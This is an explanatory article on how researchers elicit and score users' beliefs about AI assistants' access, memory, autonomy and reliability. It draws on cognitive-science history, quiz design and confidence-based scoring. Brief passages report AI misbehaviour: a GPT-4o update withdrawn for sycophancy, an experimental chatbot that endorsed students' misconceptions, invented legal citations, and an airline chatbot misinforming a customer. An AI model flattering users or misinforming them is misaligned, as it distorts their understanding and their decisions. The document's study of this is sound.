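# Measuring whether users understand what their AI assistants can do

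## What a mental model of an AI assistant is

An AI assistant is a product built around a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Assistants answer questions, and many now also act for their users by editing files, searching the web or sending email. An assistant that takes such actions through other software is called an AI agent. Users hold beliefs about what an assistant can access, what it remembers, what it will do without asking and where it tends to go wrong. Researchers use the term "mental model" for the beliefs a person uses to explain and predict what a system will do.

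A mistake in a mental model can have serious consequences. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a research workshop proposal by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), gives the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. Programmers use .gitignore to list the files that Git, the program that records a project's history, should leave out of that record, and these often include files of passwords and access keys. If the agent can read the listed files, the user may send secrets to an outside company without knowing it.

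Whether the belief is false depends on the product, and for Docker's agent it is false. According to *Ignoring files*, a page of Docker's documentation, .gitignore only hides files from the agent's listings and searches, and the agent's file-reading tool can still open them. A user who tested the belief by asking the agent to list the project's files would not see the secret file, and would probably become more confident that the agent can't read it.

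The documentation on how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, treats ignored files changed within months. In May 2026, Cursor's *Ignore files* said only that the editor's indexing, which builds a searchable catalogue of the project, skipped the files that Git ignores. By September, Cursor was telling users that the AI's context excluded those files too, but warned that terminal commands and external tools might still read them. In between, a reply in the forum thread *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore* explained that the list applied to indexing and did not restrict which files the agent could read. In another thread, *Security Issue*, a user objected that the documentation made it very hard to reach any conclusion except the wrong one. The complaint seems fair, since the user had a good reason for the false belief. To mark such a belief right or wrong, a researcher has to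 know the product, the version and the tool the agent is using.

### From theories of reasoning to control panels

The idea of a mental model is older than personal computers. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that their predictions can guide decisions. Craik's models did not have to look like the things they stood for. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of cranks and geared shafts that looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

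Philip Johnson-Laird's theory, set out in *Mental Models* (1983), began separately as an account of how people understand what they hear and read. The theory holds that people build a model whose structure matches the situation as closely as possible, and draw conclusions from it without applying rules of logic. This works well but fails in a predictable way. Suppose people are told that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. They are then told that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most people conclude that she is looking at the TV. But the part about Mark may be the true one, and then Jane can be kneeling by the fire without looking at the TV. People picture each possibility as if it were true, leave out the ways it could be false, and feel confident in their conclusion.

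Researchers who study how people use machines adopted the term in a narrower sense, to mean a person's understanding of one device. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983; journal version 1984), Kieras and Bovair taught 40 people to make a light flash on a panel of switches, buttons and lights. Half learned ten procedures by rote, some for normal operation and some for malfunctions. The other half first studied a fictional explanation of the panel, in which it fired the "phaser bank" of the starship Enterprise and power flowed through a booster into two accumulators and then to the weapon. They had to pass a test on this explanation before they learned the same ten procedures.

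Participants who knew the model learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. Over three tests, the last of them a week later, they chose a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the rote group. On the last test, the model group cut needless steps from procedures in 48% of the cases where this was possible, compared with 16% for the rote group. In a second study, participants had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. Those who knew the model reasoned from it and needed almost the minimum time, while the others reached similar answers by trial and error. Kieras's *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* reports that the science fiction element turned out to be unimportant.

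However, learning the model took 1,141 seconds on average, more than the roughly 760 seconds it saved in training. The model group was also more prone to deciding that the panel was broken without ever pressing the firing button, a mistake that accounted for 28% of its errors and 5% of the rote group's. Kieras and Bovair argue that a model helps only if a person can infer from it what to do, and that its depth matters much less than its relevance. They point out that almost everyone can use a telephone, though very few people know how the telephone system works.

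*Some Observations on Mental Models* (Norman, 1983) provides a notation that distinguishes a system, *t*, from three models. C(*t*) is an accurate description of the system, such as an engineer or teacher would write. M(*t*) is the user's mental model of the system. C(M(*t*)) is a researcher's model of the user's mental model, based on interviews or tests. The researcher can be wrong about the user's model, just as the user can be wrong about the system.

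Norman watched fairly experienced users solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. Their mental models had gaps, and they mixed up the features of similar machines. They pressed the clear key several times before each problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing. Norman regards this as sensible because the extra presses take little effort and one simple rule works for every calculator. An inaccurate belief can therefore be safe to hold, though the one about .gitignore is not.

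### Behaviour, inner workings and some neighbouring ideas

*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US National Academies, defines a user's mental model as an understanding of what a system contains, how it works and why it works that way, good enough for the user to try out an action mentally before taking it. The report also describes a more limited kind of knowledge, called a surrogate, which gives the right output for every input but doesn't explain why. Users of AI assistants can easily be able to predict what an assistant will do without understanding how it works, or the reverse. A user may know from experience that an agent asks before it runs a command, but have no idea which part of the product does the asking. Another may understand language models well and still guess wrongly about what this agent will do next. According to Kieras and Bovair's argument,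 knowing how a system works inside is useful when it helps the user predict what the system will do. By that standard, it is worth knowing where a product stores a conversation, but usually not how its neural network is laid out.

People who lack both kinds of knowledge reason by analogy with something familiar. According to the National Academies report, new users of word processors thought of them as typewriters, so they had little trouble with the letter keys but more with backspace and carriage return. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of what people believe about AI systems and found that researchers now study such analogies, and beliefs that treat the system as a person, as well as beliefs about its behaviour and inner workings.

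Trust is related to a person's mental model but distinct from it. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy treat mental models as a possible explanation of why people trust, use or reject a system. One person may trust an agent with a mailbox because they mistakenly believe it cannot send anything, while another may understand the same agent accurately and distrust it. The first person would score higher on a question about trust or liking AI, so such questions don't measure whether people understand the agent. General AI literacy is also a poor substitute, because it concerns AI as a class. Someone can explain how language models learn without knowing whether the assistant on their phone can open their photographs.

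Folk theories are harder to separate from mental models, and Sanchez and colleagues complain that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes folk theories as intuitive, informal explanations, often partial and unspoken, that guide how people act towards a technology. Experts hold them too. Two examples are the ideas that chatbots are "just autocomplete" and that they are young minds. A folk theory circulates among many users and usually covers a whole technology, whereas a mental model, as discussed here, belongs to one person and concerns one assistant under its current settings. Users who have never found out how their own assistant works probably rely on a folk theory instead.

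### The parts of an assistant

Judging a user's mental model of an assistant requires a description of the assistant itself, and Lin gives a deliberately minimal one. The central part is a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, first by having the model predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of text, then by adjusting it towards the answers that people prefer. After that, the weights stay fixed, and nothing a user types during a conversation changes them.

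The context, which is the text the product gives the model before each reply, does change. It holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the product has fetched, and it has a maximum length. Stored memory is kept separately, outside the model, in logs, user profiles, saved notes and databases. The product's software selects items from it and adds them to the context. The model can also use tools. It writes a request, for example to open a file, and the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The model then continues from there.

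Permissions determine which of these requests go ahead immediately and which first trigger a permission prompt, which asks the user for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code can by default read files without approval but needs approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or change a file.

Lin draws four distinctions from this picture. One is between how a model learned and what the finished product can do. GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, so "it only predicts the next word" is a poor guide to a product's abilities. Another is between everything the model could have written and the one answer it gave. The model assigns probabilities to many continuations and the product's settings determine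 how one is chosen, so a user who tries a question once has seen only one of the possible answers. Lin also distinguishes between memory in the weights, in the context and in outside storage. The last distinction is between competence at tasks and agency, meaning having beliefs, desires and intentions.

From these, Lin identifies six misconceptions. Three are about how models produce text: that they merely predict the next word, that they give the average of the internet, and that they copy their training data. A fourth is that the training that shapes a model's conduct is a removable filter over a neutral core. The last two, which affect everyday use the most, are about memory and minds, and people err in opposite directions on each.

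Some people think an assistant learns from every chat, like a growing diary. Others think each reply starts from nothing and the interface only makes the assistant appear continuous. Neither view fits an assistant that has fixed weights but also stores memory. Lin's diagram of the system also allows for a company reusing its logs to train a later model, so "My chats train the model" is false of the model in use but may be true of a later one. Lin suggests asking where a given product stores information and how it reuses it, rather than whether the model remembers.

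The American Psychological Association warns authors that the organisation running a generative AI will likely have access to whatever they enter. Lin criticises the warning for lumping together products with different storage rules. That is a reasonable criticism of the warning's accuracy, but the warning is still a safe rule for someone holding a confidential manuscript. It is crude and errs on the side of caution, like the extra presses of the clear key that Norman describes.

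Users also make opposite mistakes about an assistant's mind. Those who take it for a unified subject with stable goals and feelings read fluent, friendly prose as evidence of intentions. Those who think it understands nothing overlook how much it can do, including reasoning over several steps. Lin holds that current models have real functional understanding in limited domains but lack human-like understanding and consciousness, and grants that the framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand. Researchers can measure users' beliefs without resolving that dispute. They have no agreed answer for scoring a belief like "it understands me", but they can check an expectation that follows from it, such as "it will know not to delete my only copy".

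Lin's paper is a conceptual argument with no new data. It describes the errors people can make but does not estimate how many people make them.

### Four things to be wrong about

A user's beliefs about an assistant can be wrong in four areas. The examples below apply only to the products named, under the settings their makers describe.

| Object of belief | What it covers | A true belief | A false belief |
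|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The data, accounts and tools that the assistant can reach under its current settings | "A terminal command may open a file that Cursor's ignore list blocks." | "Docker's agent can't open a file that .gitignore lists." |
| Memory | Information that the assistant can reuse later, in weights, conversation or separate storage | "It can bring up last month's chat if the product saved it and puts it back into the context." | "When I correct it, the correction changes the model's weights on the spot." |
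| Autonomy | How much the assistant does without asking | "By default, Claude Code reads files without asking me." | "If I tell Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, that approval ends with the session." |
| Failure modes | Recurring ways in which the assistant goes wrong | "It can cite court cases that don't exist." | "A company's own chatbot can't misinform me about the company." |

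The false belief about autonomy is easy to form. In Claude Code, approval for file edits ends with the session, but approval for a shell command is permanent for that command in that project. A user who has learned the rule for edits could reasonably assume it applies to shell commands too. The beliefs about failure modes come from two legal cases that Lin cites. *Mata v. Avianca* exposed case citations that an AI had invented, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot.

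An agent's access to tools is different from its autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse because both seem to measure how powerful the agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to run without its user's involvement. In the paper's example, an agent that can use only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums all day without supervision has little access and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback is the reverse. The paper ranks autonomy by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A user can misjudge that role even if they know which tools the agent has.

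These mistakes matter most when the user is expected to notice trouble. Much of the protection around AI agents consists of users checking, approving, correcting or stopping them, which requires knowing where to look. Someone who thinks an approval lapsed last night will not watch for the command running again this morning, and someone who has never heard of invented citations has no reason to check whether a citation exists. Access may be the hardest case, because Claude Code reads files without a permission prompt by default, so nothing alerts a user who believes a file is out of reach. Anthropic lets users write a rule that denies the agent access to sensitive files, but a user has to suspect that the agent could open those files before writing one.

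## How users' beliefs are drawn out and scored

A user who wrongly thinks an assistant can't access a file may never say so, because the subject doesn't come up. Researchers therefore have to draw such beliefs out through elicitation, which means any procedure that gets people to reveal their mental model in a form others can examine. Sanchez and colleagues sort these procedures into four families. The first is led by the researcher and covers interviews and open questions. The second is led by the participant, who talks through a task (think-aloud) or explains the system to someone else (teach-back). The third is structured judgments, which include quizzes and tests in which people predict what a system will do. The fourth is things that participants make or arrange, such as drawings and sorted cards.

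Suppose Nadia has given an AI assistant access to her email and calendar. The assistant can read all her messages, including archived ones. It can draft replies but asks before sending them. It can also create and move calendar events without asking, and the calendar then emails every guest about the change. Nadia believes that the assistant sees only the messages she shows it and that nobody hears from her account until she approves a message, so she underestimates both the assistant's access and its autonomy.

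### Four ways to draw out a belief

An interviewer might ask Nadia how the assistant would find an old invoice. She might answer that she would have to find the message herself and show it to the assistant, as she would with a new colleague. The interviewer would learn both her belief and the analogy behind it, which few people would think to include in a questionnaire.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews about chatbots that save information and later retrieve it for the context (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). Some participants thought of memory as a temporary store confined to one conversation, some as an extension of the training data, and some as a mechanism that actively processes information. Many admitted that they did not understand it. Users who believed that memory ends with the conversation opened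 a new chat when the assistant got stuck on a bad instruction, a habit that a true-or-false question about the belief would not have revealed.

Interviews are much worse at showing how common a belief is. They also depend heavily on the interviewer's skill at designing questions, according to *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of ways to test whether people understand AI systems. A question can also create a belief the user didn't have before. For example, Nadia may never have thought about her archive until the interviewer mentioned it, and may then make up an answer and defend it.

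In a think-aloud session, Nadia would move Thursday's meeting to Friday while saying what is going through her mind. She might say, "Once it's moved, I'll write and ask the others if Friday suits them," which shows that she doesn't expect the calendar to notify them first. She might never have mentioned this in an interview, because she doesn't think of it as a belief about the assistant. But the session wouldn't reveal her beliefs about her archive, because the task doesn't involve it. Transcribing and analysing what people say also takes a lot of time.

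In a teach-back session, Nadia would explain the assistant to a colleague who has just started using it. This shows how her beliefs fit together and where she has nothing to say. But explaining something also improves a person's understanding of it. *Measures for explainable AI* reports that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand a complex system, and that having to explain it can correct this. While explaining, Nadia may realise that she doesn't know how the assistant found last week's invoice, and go and look. A researcher who tests her afterwards would then no longer be measuring the beliefs she arrived with. It would be safer to leave the teach-back until last or give it to a separate group.

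People don't always repair the gap. The same review describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect a simple but misleading picture. If the colleague objects that the assistant once quoted a message nobody had shown it, Nadia could reply that she must have shown it the message and forgotten.

With structured judgments, everyone answers the same questions. A comprehension item might read, "True or false: the assistant can read messages that I have archived." For a prediction item, users might read about a request to move a meeting with three guests and say what will happen next. Researchers can count the answers, compare groups and repeat the test after people have used the assistant for a while. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how chatbots changed the beliefs of 24 students who were looking for errors in machine learning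 programs. They chose a quiz because interviews, though richer, do not support a quantitative analysis of change.

A quiz can reveal only the beliefs its writers thought to ask about. To reduce this problem, Bo and colleagues based their quiz statements on beliefs and misconceptions people had expressed in pilot sessions. Those sessions also showed that participants who just typed a request like "tell me what's wrong with the code" revealed little about what they believed. In the main study, participants therefore had to write down their own hypotheses before they took the quiz or used a chatbot. Records of what people type to an assistant probably have the same weakness, because people can make a request without saying how they expect the assistant to carry it out.

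Users can also predict correctly for poor reasons. Nadia might predict that the guests will get an email because she remembers it happening once, without knowing that the calendar sends it. *Measures for explainable AI* therefore recommends asking for a confidence rating and an explanation with each prediction, and choosing cases with a clear rationale. It describes a group of studies that took a similar approach, in which participants watched a replay of a strategy game between two software agents. The researchers paused the replay every few decisions to ask what an agent would do next. After the next stretch of play, participants described what the agent had done and explained their prediction. In one experiment, they also pointed out what they considered errors in the agent's reasoning.

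Asking people how well they understand an assistant can't replace these methods. The review includes a satisfaction scale with items such as "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works", but warns that people can feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. Nadia would probably rate herself highly because she has never seen the assistant do anything she couldn't explain.

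In a drawing task, a researcher could ask Nadia to sketch herself, the assistant, her mailbox, her calendar and the people she writes to, with arrows showing how information travels between them. People may find these routes easier to draw than to describe. If Nadia draws an arrow to the assistant from herself but none from the mailbox, she may believe that the assistant gets information only from her. But she may also have forgotten the mailbox arrow or thought it too obvious to include.

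In a card sort, Nadia would get cards that say "open an archived message", "send a reply" and "move a meeting", and put each one in a pile for things the assistant does alone, things it asks about first or things it can't do. This quickly maps her beliefs about the assistant's autonomy, but not her reasons for them. In the more usual kind of card sort, people group concepts by similarity, which can yield sparse data according to *Measures for explainable AI*. Researchers have used both drawing and sorting to study related technologies. Sanchez and colleagues cite one study in which people drew the surroundings of voice assistants and another on how drivers categorise driver-assistance functions.

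To score interviews, explanations and drawings, researchers commonly break them into propositions, which are single claims such as "the calendar emails the guests", and compare these with an expert's. In an example from *Measures for explainable AI*, an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. The share of these that also appears in a user's explanation suggests how complete the user's model is. Researchers should count false claims as well as missing ones, because completeness doesn't measure false beliefs. If Nadia made five claims about her assistant and three of them matched an expert's six, her model would be 50% complete, but the two unmatched claims could be false and get her into trouble.

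The four families of methods can give different results for the same person. The review cites evidence that different methods can converge, but also a study in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. It recommends using more than one method. It also suggests giving the elicitation tasks to 10 or 12 representative people and, if those with better mental models also perform better, measuring only performance in later studies. That seems risky for AI agents. Nadia's performance in managing her calendar could look excellent for months despite both of her false beliefs, until the assistant moved a meeting she had only been thinking of moving.

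### How researchers choose among the methods

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a review of 88 studies, found that researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the customs of their research community than on what they thought a mental model was. This was especially true for systems that make or explain predictions, and for autonomous and driver-assist vehicles. Two studies may therefore reach different conclusions about users partly because the researchers trained in different fields. The review offers nine guidelines to make the choice more deliberate.

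It also found that some studies evaluate what people understand about a specific system, while others probe what they believe about a whole class of systems, to bring out folk theories. "Can your assistant read your archived mail?" has a correct answer for Nadia, but "Do AI assistants read people's email?" doesn't, because some do and some don't. Surveys of the public have the same difficulty when they ask whether a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, since some products search stored documents and others don't. Answers to such questions can still show which folk theories are popular, but it would be a mistake to report them all as errors.

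The review found that researchers now elicit analogies too. These are harder to score. A researcher can't mark Nadia's comparison of the assistant to a new colleague as true or false, but can mark the expectation she draws from it, that the assistant won't find an invoice unless she shows it the message.

Cena and Grasso (2025), in *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents*, reviewed 48 studies of chatbots and voice assistants published between 2000 and 2023, and found inconsistent methods and no standard way to evaluate users' mental models. They also found that an agent's communication style, embodiment and role influence what users believe about it. If Nadia's assistant had a warmer manner or a human-looking avatar, she might describe its abilities differently, even though it would have the same access to her mailbox. Researchers who describe an assistant on paper, without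 showing participants the real product, may therefore be measuring reactions to their description. One limitation of the review is that it ends before assistants that act through many tools became common.

### Establishing what is true

To score a user's belief, a researcher needs an answer key, a record of what that user's assistant can do. The key depends on the product, the user's subscription plan and settings, and the date. For example, an administrator might have blocked calendar access on Nadia's work account but left it on for a colleague's. If asked whether their assistant can read their calendar, the two of them could give opposite answers and both be right.

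In a quiz by Bo and colleagues, students worked on two programs with different planted errors and judged the same 12 statements about each. Six statements were true of each program. Two were true of both and two were false of both, so the correct answers to the other eight depended on the program. A study of assistants could do the same with two products, or with one product under two settings. Participants who relied on general ideas about AI would then do badly on the statements whose correct answers differ.

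The wording of an item needs as much care as the facts. "Can the assistant send email?" could mean that it has a tool for sending email, that Nadia's settings allow it to use the tool, that it will use the tool without asking, or that something else it does will cause an email to go out. For Nadia's assistant, the answers are yes, yes, no and yes. If the answer key is just "yes", she loses a point for answering "no", which is correct under the third reading. The item "If I ask the assistant to move a meeting, the guests will get an email before I approve anything" is clumsier but has only one correct answer.

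An answer key can be based on documentation, but the shifting accounts of Cursor's ignore list show that documentation may be incomplete or open to misreading. Testing the assistant is better, though only a successful attempt is conclusive. It proves that the assistant can do something under its current settings, while a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't. A researcher who tried only the file listing with Docker's agent would put a false answer in the key. Claims that an assistant *cannot* do something need tests by every route the product offers, and these claims matter most to someone with secrets to protect.

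Reliability requires a different kind of answer key, because an assistant may handle a request correctly on one occasion and not on the next. Hoefer (2025) uses an AI-augmented calendar as a case study of how AI-augmented systems make it harder for users to form mental models. Suppose that Nadia's calendar assistant gets the time zone right in 18 out of 20 attempts at the same request. The key should then give a success rate of 90%, with a margin of error from about 70% to 97%. Marking the statement "it gets time zones right" as true or false would leave out the success rate, which Nadia needs to decide how often to check.

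Answer keys also go out of date when models change. In April 2025, as Bo and colleagues recount, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its users. The correct answer to a question about how readily ChatGPT would contradict a mistaken user therefore changed when OpenAI withdrew the update, even though users had not changed any settings. A researcher who wrote the key just before the withdrawal and ran the study a month later would have marked some well-informed people wrong.

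The practical remedy is to test the assistant on the same days as the participants and to publish its version and settings with the results. It would also help to ask people when and how they formed a belief. A user who read the documentation in spring and has an outdated belief in autumn needs a notice about the change. Someone who never knew the setting existed gives the same wrong answer but needs a different kind of help.

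### Turning answers into scores

The simplest score is the percentage of correct answers. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate the assistant. Suppose a quiz has 20 statements that each credit an assistant with some ability, 10 true and 10 false. User A says yes to 9 of the true statements and 6 of the false ones. User B says yes to 4 of the true ones and 1 of the false ones. A correctly accepts 9 statements and rejects 4, while B correctly accepts 4 and rejects 9, so both score 65%.

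| Measure | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False statements accepted | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Percentage correct | 65% | 65% |
| Signed error | +25 points | −25 points |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Bias, *c* | −0.77 | +0.77 |

Signed error shows whether a user overestimates or underestimates the assistant. For a quiz like this one, it is the percentage of statements the user accepts minus the percentage that are true. User A accepts 15 of the 20, or 75%, when only 50% are true, and overestimates the assistant by 25 points. User B accepts 25% and underestimates it by the same amount. For reliability, the equivalent is the success rate a user expects minus the real one. But opposite mistakes cancel out, so a user who accepted five true statements and five false ones would have a signed error of zero despite doing no better than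 chance.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates what a person can tell apart from how readily they say yes. It uses two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of true statements that the user accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of false statements that the user accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The two scores are:

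*d′* = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The scoring assumes that each statement seems more or less plausible to the user, who says yes to any that pass a personal threshold. *d′* measures discrimination, the ability to tell what an assistant can do from what it can't. It is how much more plausible the true statements seem than the false ones, in standard deviations. *c* gives the position of the threshold. It is zero for a user who leans neither way, negative for one who says yes too readily and positive for one who says no too readily.

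For user A, H is 0.9 and F is 0.6. The corresponding z values are 1.28 and 0.25, so *d′* is 1.03 and *c* is −0.77. For user B, H is 0.4 and F is 0.1, with z values of −0.25 and −1.28, which give the same *d′* but a *c* of +0.77. A and B are equally good at telling real abilities from imaginary ones, but A overestimates the assistant and B underestimates it. A course on what the assistant can do might help both, whereas a general warning to be sceptical would reduce A's overestimation but worsen B's underestimation.

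The mix of true and false statements in a quiz also affects these scores less than it affects percentage correct. If 15 of the 20 statements were true and the two users kept the same hit and false alarm rates, A would be expected to score 77.5% and B 52.5%. A would look far better informed, even though neither user's *d′* or *c* had changed.

Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, so they can look optimistic about AI if every item says the assistant can do something. Phrasing half the items as denials, such as "The assistant can't open attachments", corrects for this. The score is then how often the user credits the assistant with an ability, whether by agreeing that it can do something or by disagreeing that it can't. Someone who agrees with every item would credit it with about half the abilities.

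Twenty statements are also very few for judging one person. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for A's *d′* runs from about −0.3 to 2.3, so A may be unable to tell true statements from false ones. The interval for *c* runs from about −1.4 to −0.1, which is barely enough to conclude that A leans towards yes. Short quizzes are more useful for comparing groups. When someone accepts every true statement or no false ones, z becomes infinite, so researchers commonly add half an acceptance to each count and one statement to each total. Item response models estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each person, and they make better use of the answers when some questions are much harder than others.

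Yes-or-no answers also leave out how sure people are. In the quiz by Bo and colleagues, participants moved a slider from −100, for certainty that a statement was false, through 0, for unsure, to 100, for certainty that it was true. The researchers reversed the sign for false statements, so that a positive number always meant a correct belief. Confidence-weighted accuracy is then the average of these numbers over all statements and participants. For one person and N statements, it is:

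confidence-weighted accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

where each s is the person's rating of one statement after the reversal. Count-based accuracy is the share of statements for which s is above zero.

Count-based accuracy and confidence-weighted accuracy can rank people in opposite orders. A user who is right about nine of 12 statements with a confidence of 20, and wrong about the other three with a confidence of 80, scores 75% on the count but −5 on the weighted measure. Another user, who is right about seven statements at 80 and wrong about five at 20, scores 58% and +38. The second user knows fewer facts but is less likely to act on a false belief. Count-based accuracy also treats "unsure" as wrong, although a user who is unsure whether an assistant can delete messages may look it up, while one who is wrongly certain that it can't will not.

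In the experiment, students used one chatbot that tended to endorse their misconceptions and another that tended to correct them. After adjusting for students' prior beliefs, the researchers estimated that the agreeable chatbot lowered confidence-weighted accuracy by about 22 points on the 200-point scale, an effect that varied with how often students normally used AI. They found no significant effect on count-based accuracy, so with that score alone they would have concluded that the chatbot's agreeableness did not affect students' beliefs. Because the quiz tested beliefs about a debugging task rather than about the chatbots, only the scoring method carries over to the study of assistants.

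When people state their confidence as a probability, researchers can check it against what happens. Calibration error does this by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence and finding the gap, in each group, between average confidence and the actual rate of success. The overall error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − success rate_b|

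where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Say that Nadia makes predictions about 40 requests. She is 90% confident about 20 of them, of which the assistant gets 14 right (70%), and 60% confident about the other 20, of which it gets 13 right (65%). The gaps are 20 points and 5 points, so her calibration error is 12.5 points. Keeping the signs gives an average of +7.5, which means that on the whole she overestimates the assistant.

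Users need discrimination as well as good calibration to supervise an assistant, because only discrimination helps them decide which requests to check. The assistant succeeded in 27 of the 40 cases, so if Nadia had said "67.5%" every time, her calibration error would have been zero, but she would have had no idea which requests to check.

The Brier score reflects both how well someone's confidence matches the outcomes and how well they tell likely successes from likely failures. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure). Perfect predictions score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Bo and colleagues used a version that runs from 0 to 2 to check how much their students knew about machine learning before the experiment. The average score was 0.69, and students answered about three of the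 five questions correctly. A single number is convenient for screening participants, but it doesn't show whether someone with a bad score was overconfident or couldn't tell the cases apart.

### Which mistakes do the damage

All of these formulas treat an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, but one is usually worse for the user. Which one is worse depends on what the belief is about.

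| Object of belief | If Nadia underestimates it | If Nadia overestimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | She leaves passwords in her archive, thinking that the assistant can't read them. | She assumes that it has checked a colleague's calendar, which it can't see. |
| Memory | A private remark turns up in a later conversation. | She relies on an instruction that it no longer has. |
| Autonomy | She mentions a possible new date, and the guests receive it as a decision. | She waits for it to answer an invitation, and it waits for her. |
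| Reliability | She rechecks work that was fine, or stops using it. | She misses a meeting because she didn't check the time zone. |

Underestimating an assistant's access or autonomy is usually more dangerous than overestimating it, because people expose things they would otherwise protect and fail to monitor the assistant when they should. The damage may be permanent, since nobody can take back a password sent to an outside company. Overestimating access or autonomy is mostly an inconvenience, although the example of the unseen calendar shows that it can be worse. With reliability, overestimation is the more dangerous mistake, because people stop checking the assistant's work. Either mistake about memory can cause harm, and much depends on whether the user is worried about a secret or relying on an instruction.

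A score can reflect this by weighting the two kinds of error differently. If the quiz is about access, for example, a user might get 5 penalty points for overlooking a real ability and 1 for believing in an imaginary one. User A, who overlooks one ability and imagines six, then gets 11 points, while user B, who overlooks six and imagines one, gets 31. If the quiz is about reliability, with statements such as "it always gets the time zone right", the weights should be reversed, which gives A 31 points and B 11. A and B have identical percentages and identical discrimination, but B is in much more danger when the subject is access, and A is when the subject is reliability.

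On the access quiz, someone who said yes to every statement would get only 50% right, but their penalty would be 10, slightly less than user A's. A user who accepted nine true statements and one false one would do better than both, with a penalty of 6. Assuming that an assistant can reach everything is a crude but fairly safe rule for people who have no time to learn the details. But someone who took it seriously might refuse to connect the assistant to anything, and a weight of 1 for accepting a false statement would then be too low.

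The weights are judgments about harm, so data on beliefs cannot supply them. A journalist with confidential sources should set them differently from someone who uses an assistant to plan dinners. Researchers can report errors separately for access, memory, autonomy and reliability, and keep overestimates apart from underestimates. If Nadia had a *c* of +0.77 on access and −0.77 on reliability, her average would be zero and she would appear unbiased, even though she was making the more dangerous mistake on both.

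## Surveys of what the public thinks chatbots do

Surveys of the wider public can show how common a belief is. Several surveys, most of them in the United States, now test what people know about chatbots. They usually ask about chatbots or "AI" as a class, so their answer keys are less reliable than one for Nadia's assistant would be.

### What happens when someone asks a question

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,301 US adults and weighted the answers to represent the country. They made the dataset public, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses it. 86% said correctly that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 39% knew that AI had learned to write by reading huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written rules for it, and 23% thought people had typed in answers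 to millions of questions.

People did even worse at saying what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. The last column of the table, added to the survey's results, gives something a person might expect if they believed the answer.

| Answer chosen | Share of adults | What a believer might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | The same question gets the same answer every time, and every source exists. |
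| Guessing what words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% | Answers vary, and some are false. |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | An unusual request gets a stock reply. |
| Passing the question to a human, who writes the answer | 6% | A stranger reads everything the user types. |

The survey counted only the answer about guessing words as correct. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing it and 44% choosing the database. The margin of error was 3.2 points for the whole sample, but it is nearly 6 points for regular users if they are the roughly 30% who used chatbots at least sometimes. Regular users may therefore know slightly more or less than other people, but they are unlikely to know much more.

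The database answer is partly right, because many products now search the web or a set of documents before they reply. Tom's Guide's *New study reveals people are ditching Google for AI tools like ChatGPT* describes chatbots taking over the work of a search engine. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*. People who mostly encounter AI through these summaries have good reason to think that it looks things up. The word "exact" is still false, because the model composes the reply even after a search and can misreport the pages it found. But respondents could choose only one answer, so anyone who knew that a product searches first and then predicts words could not report both steps.

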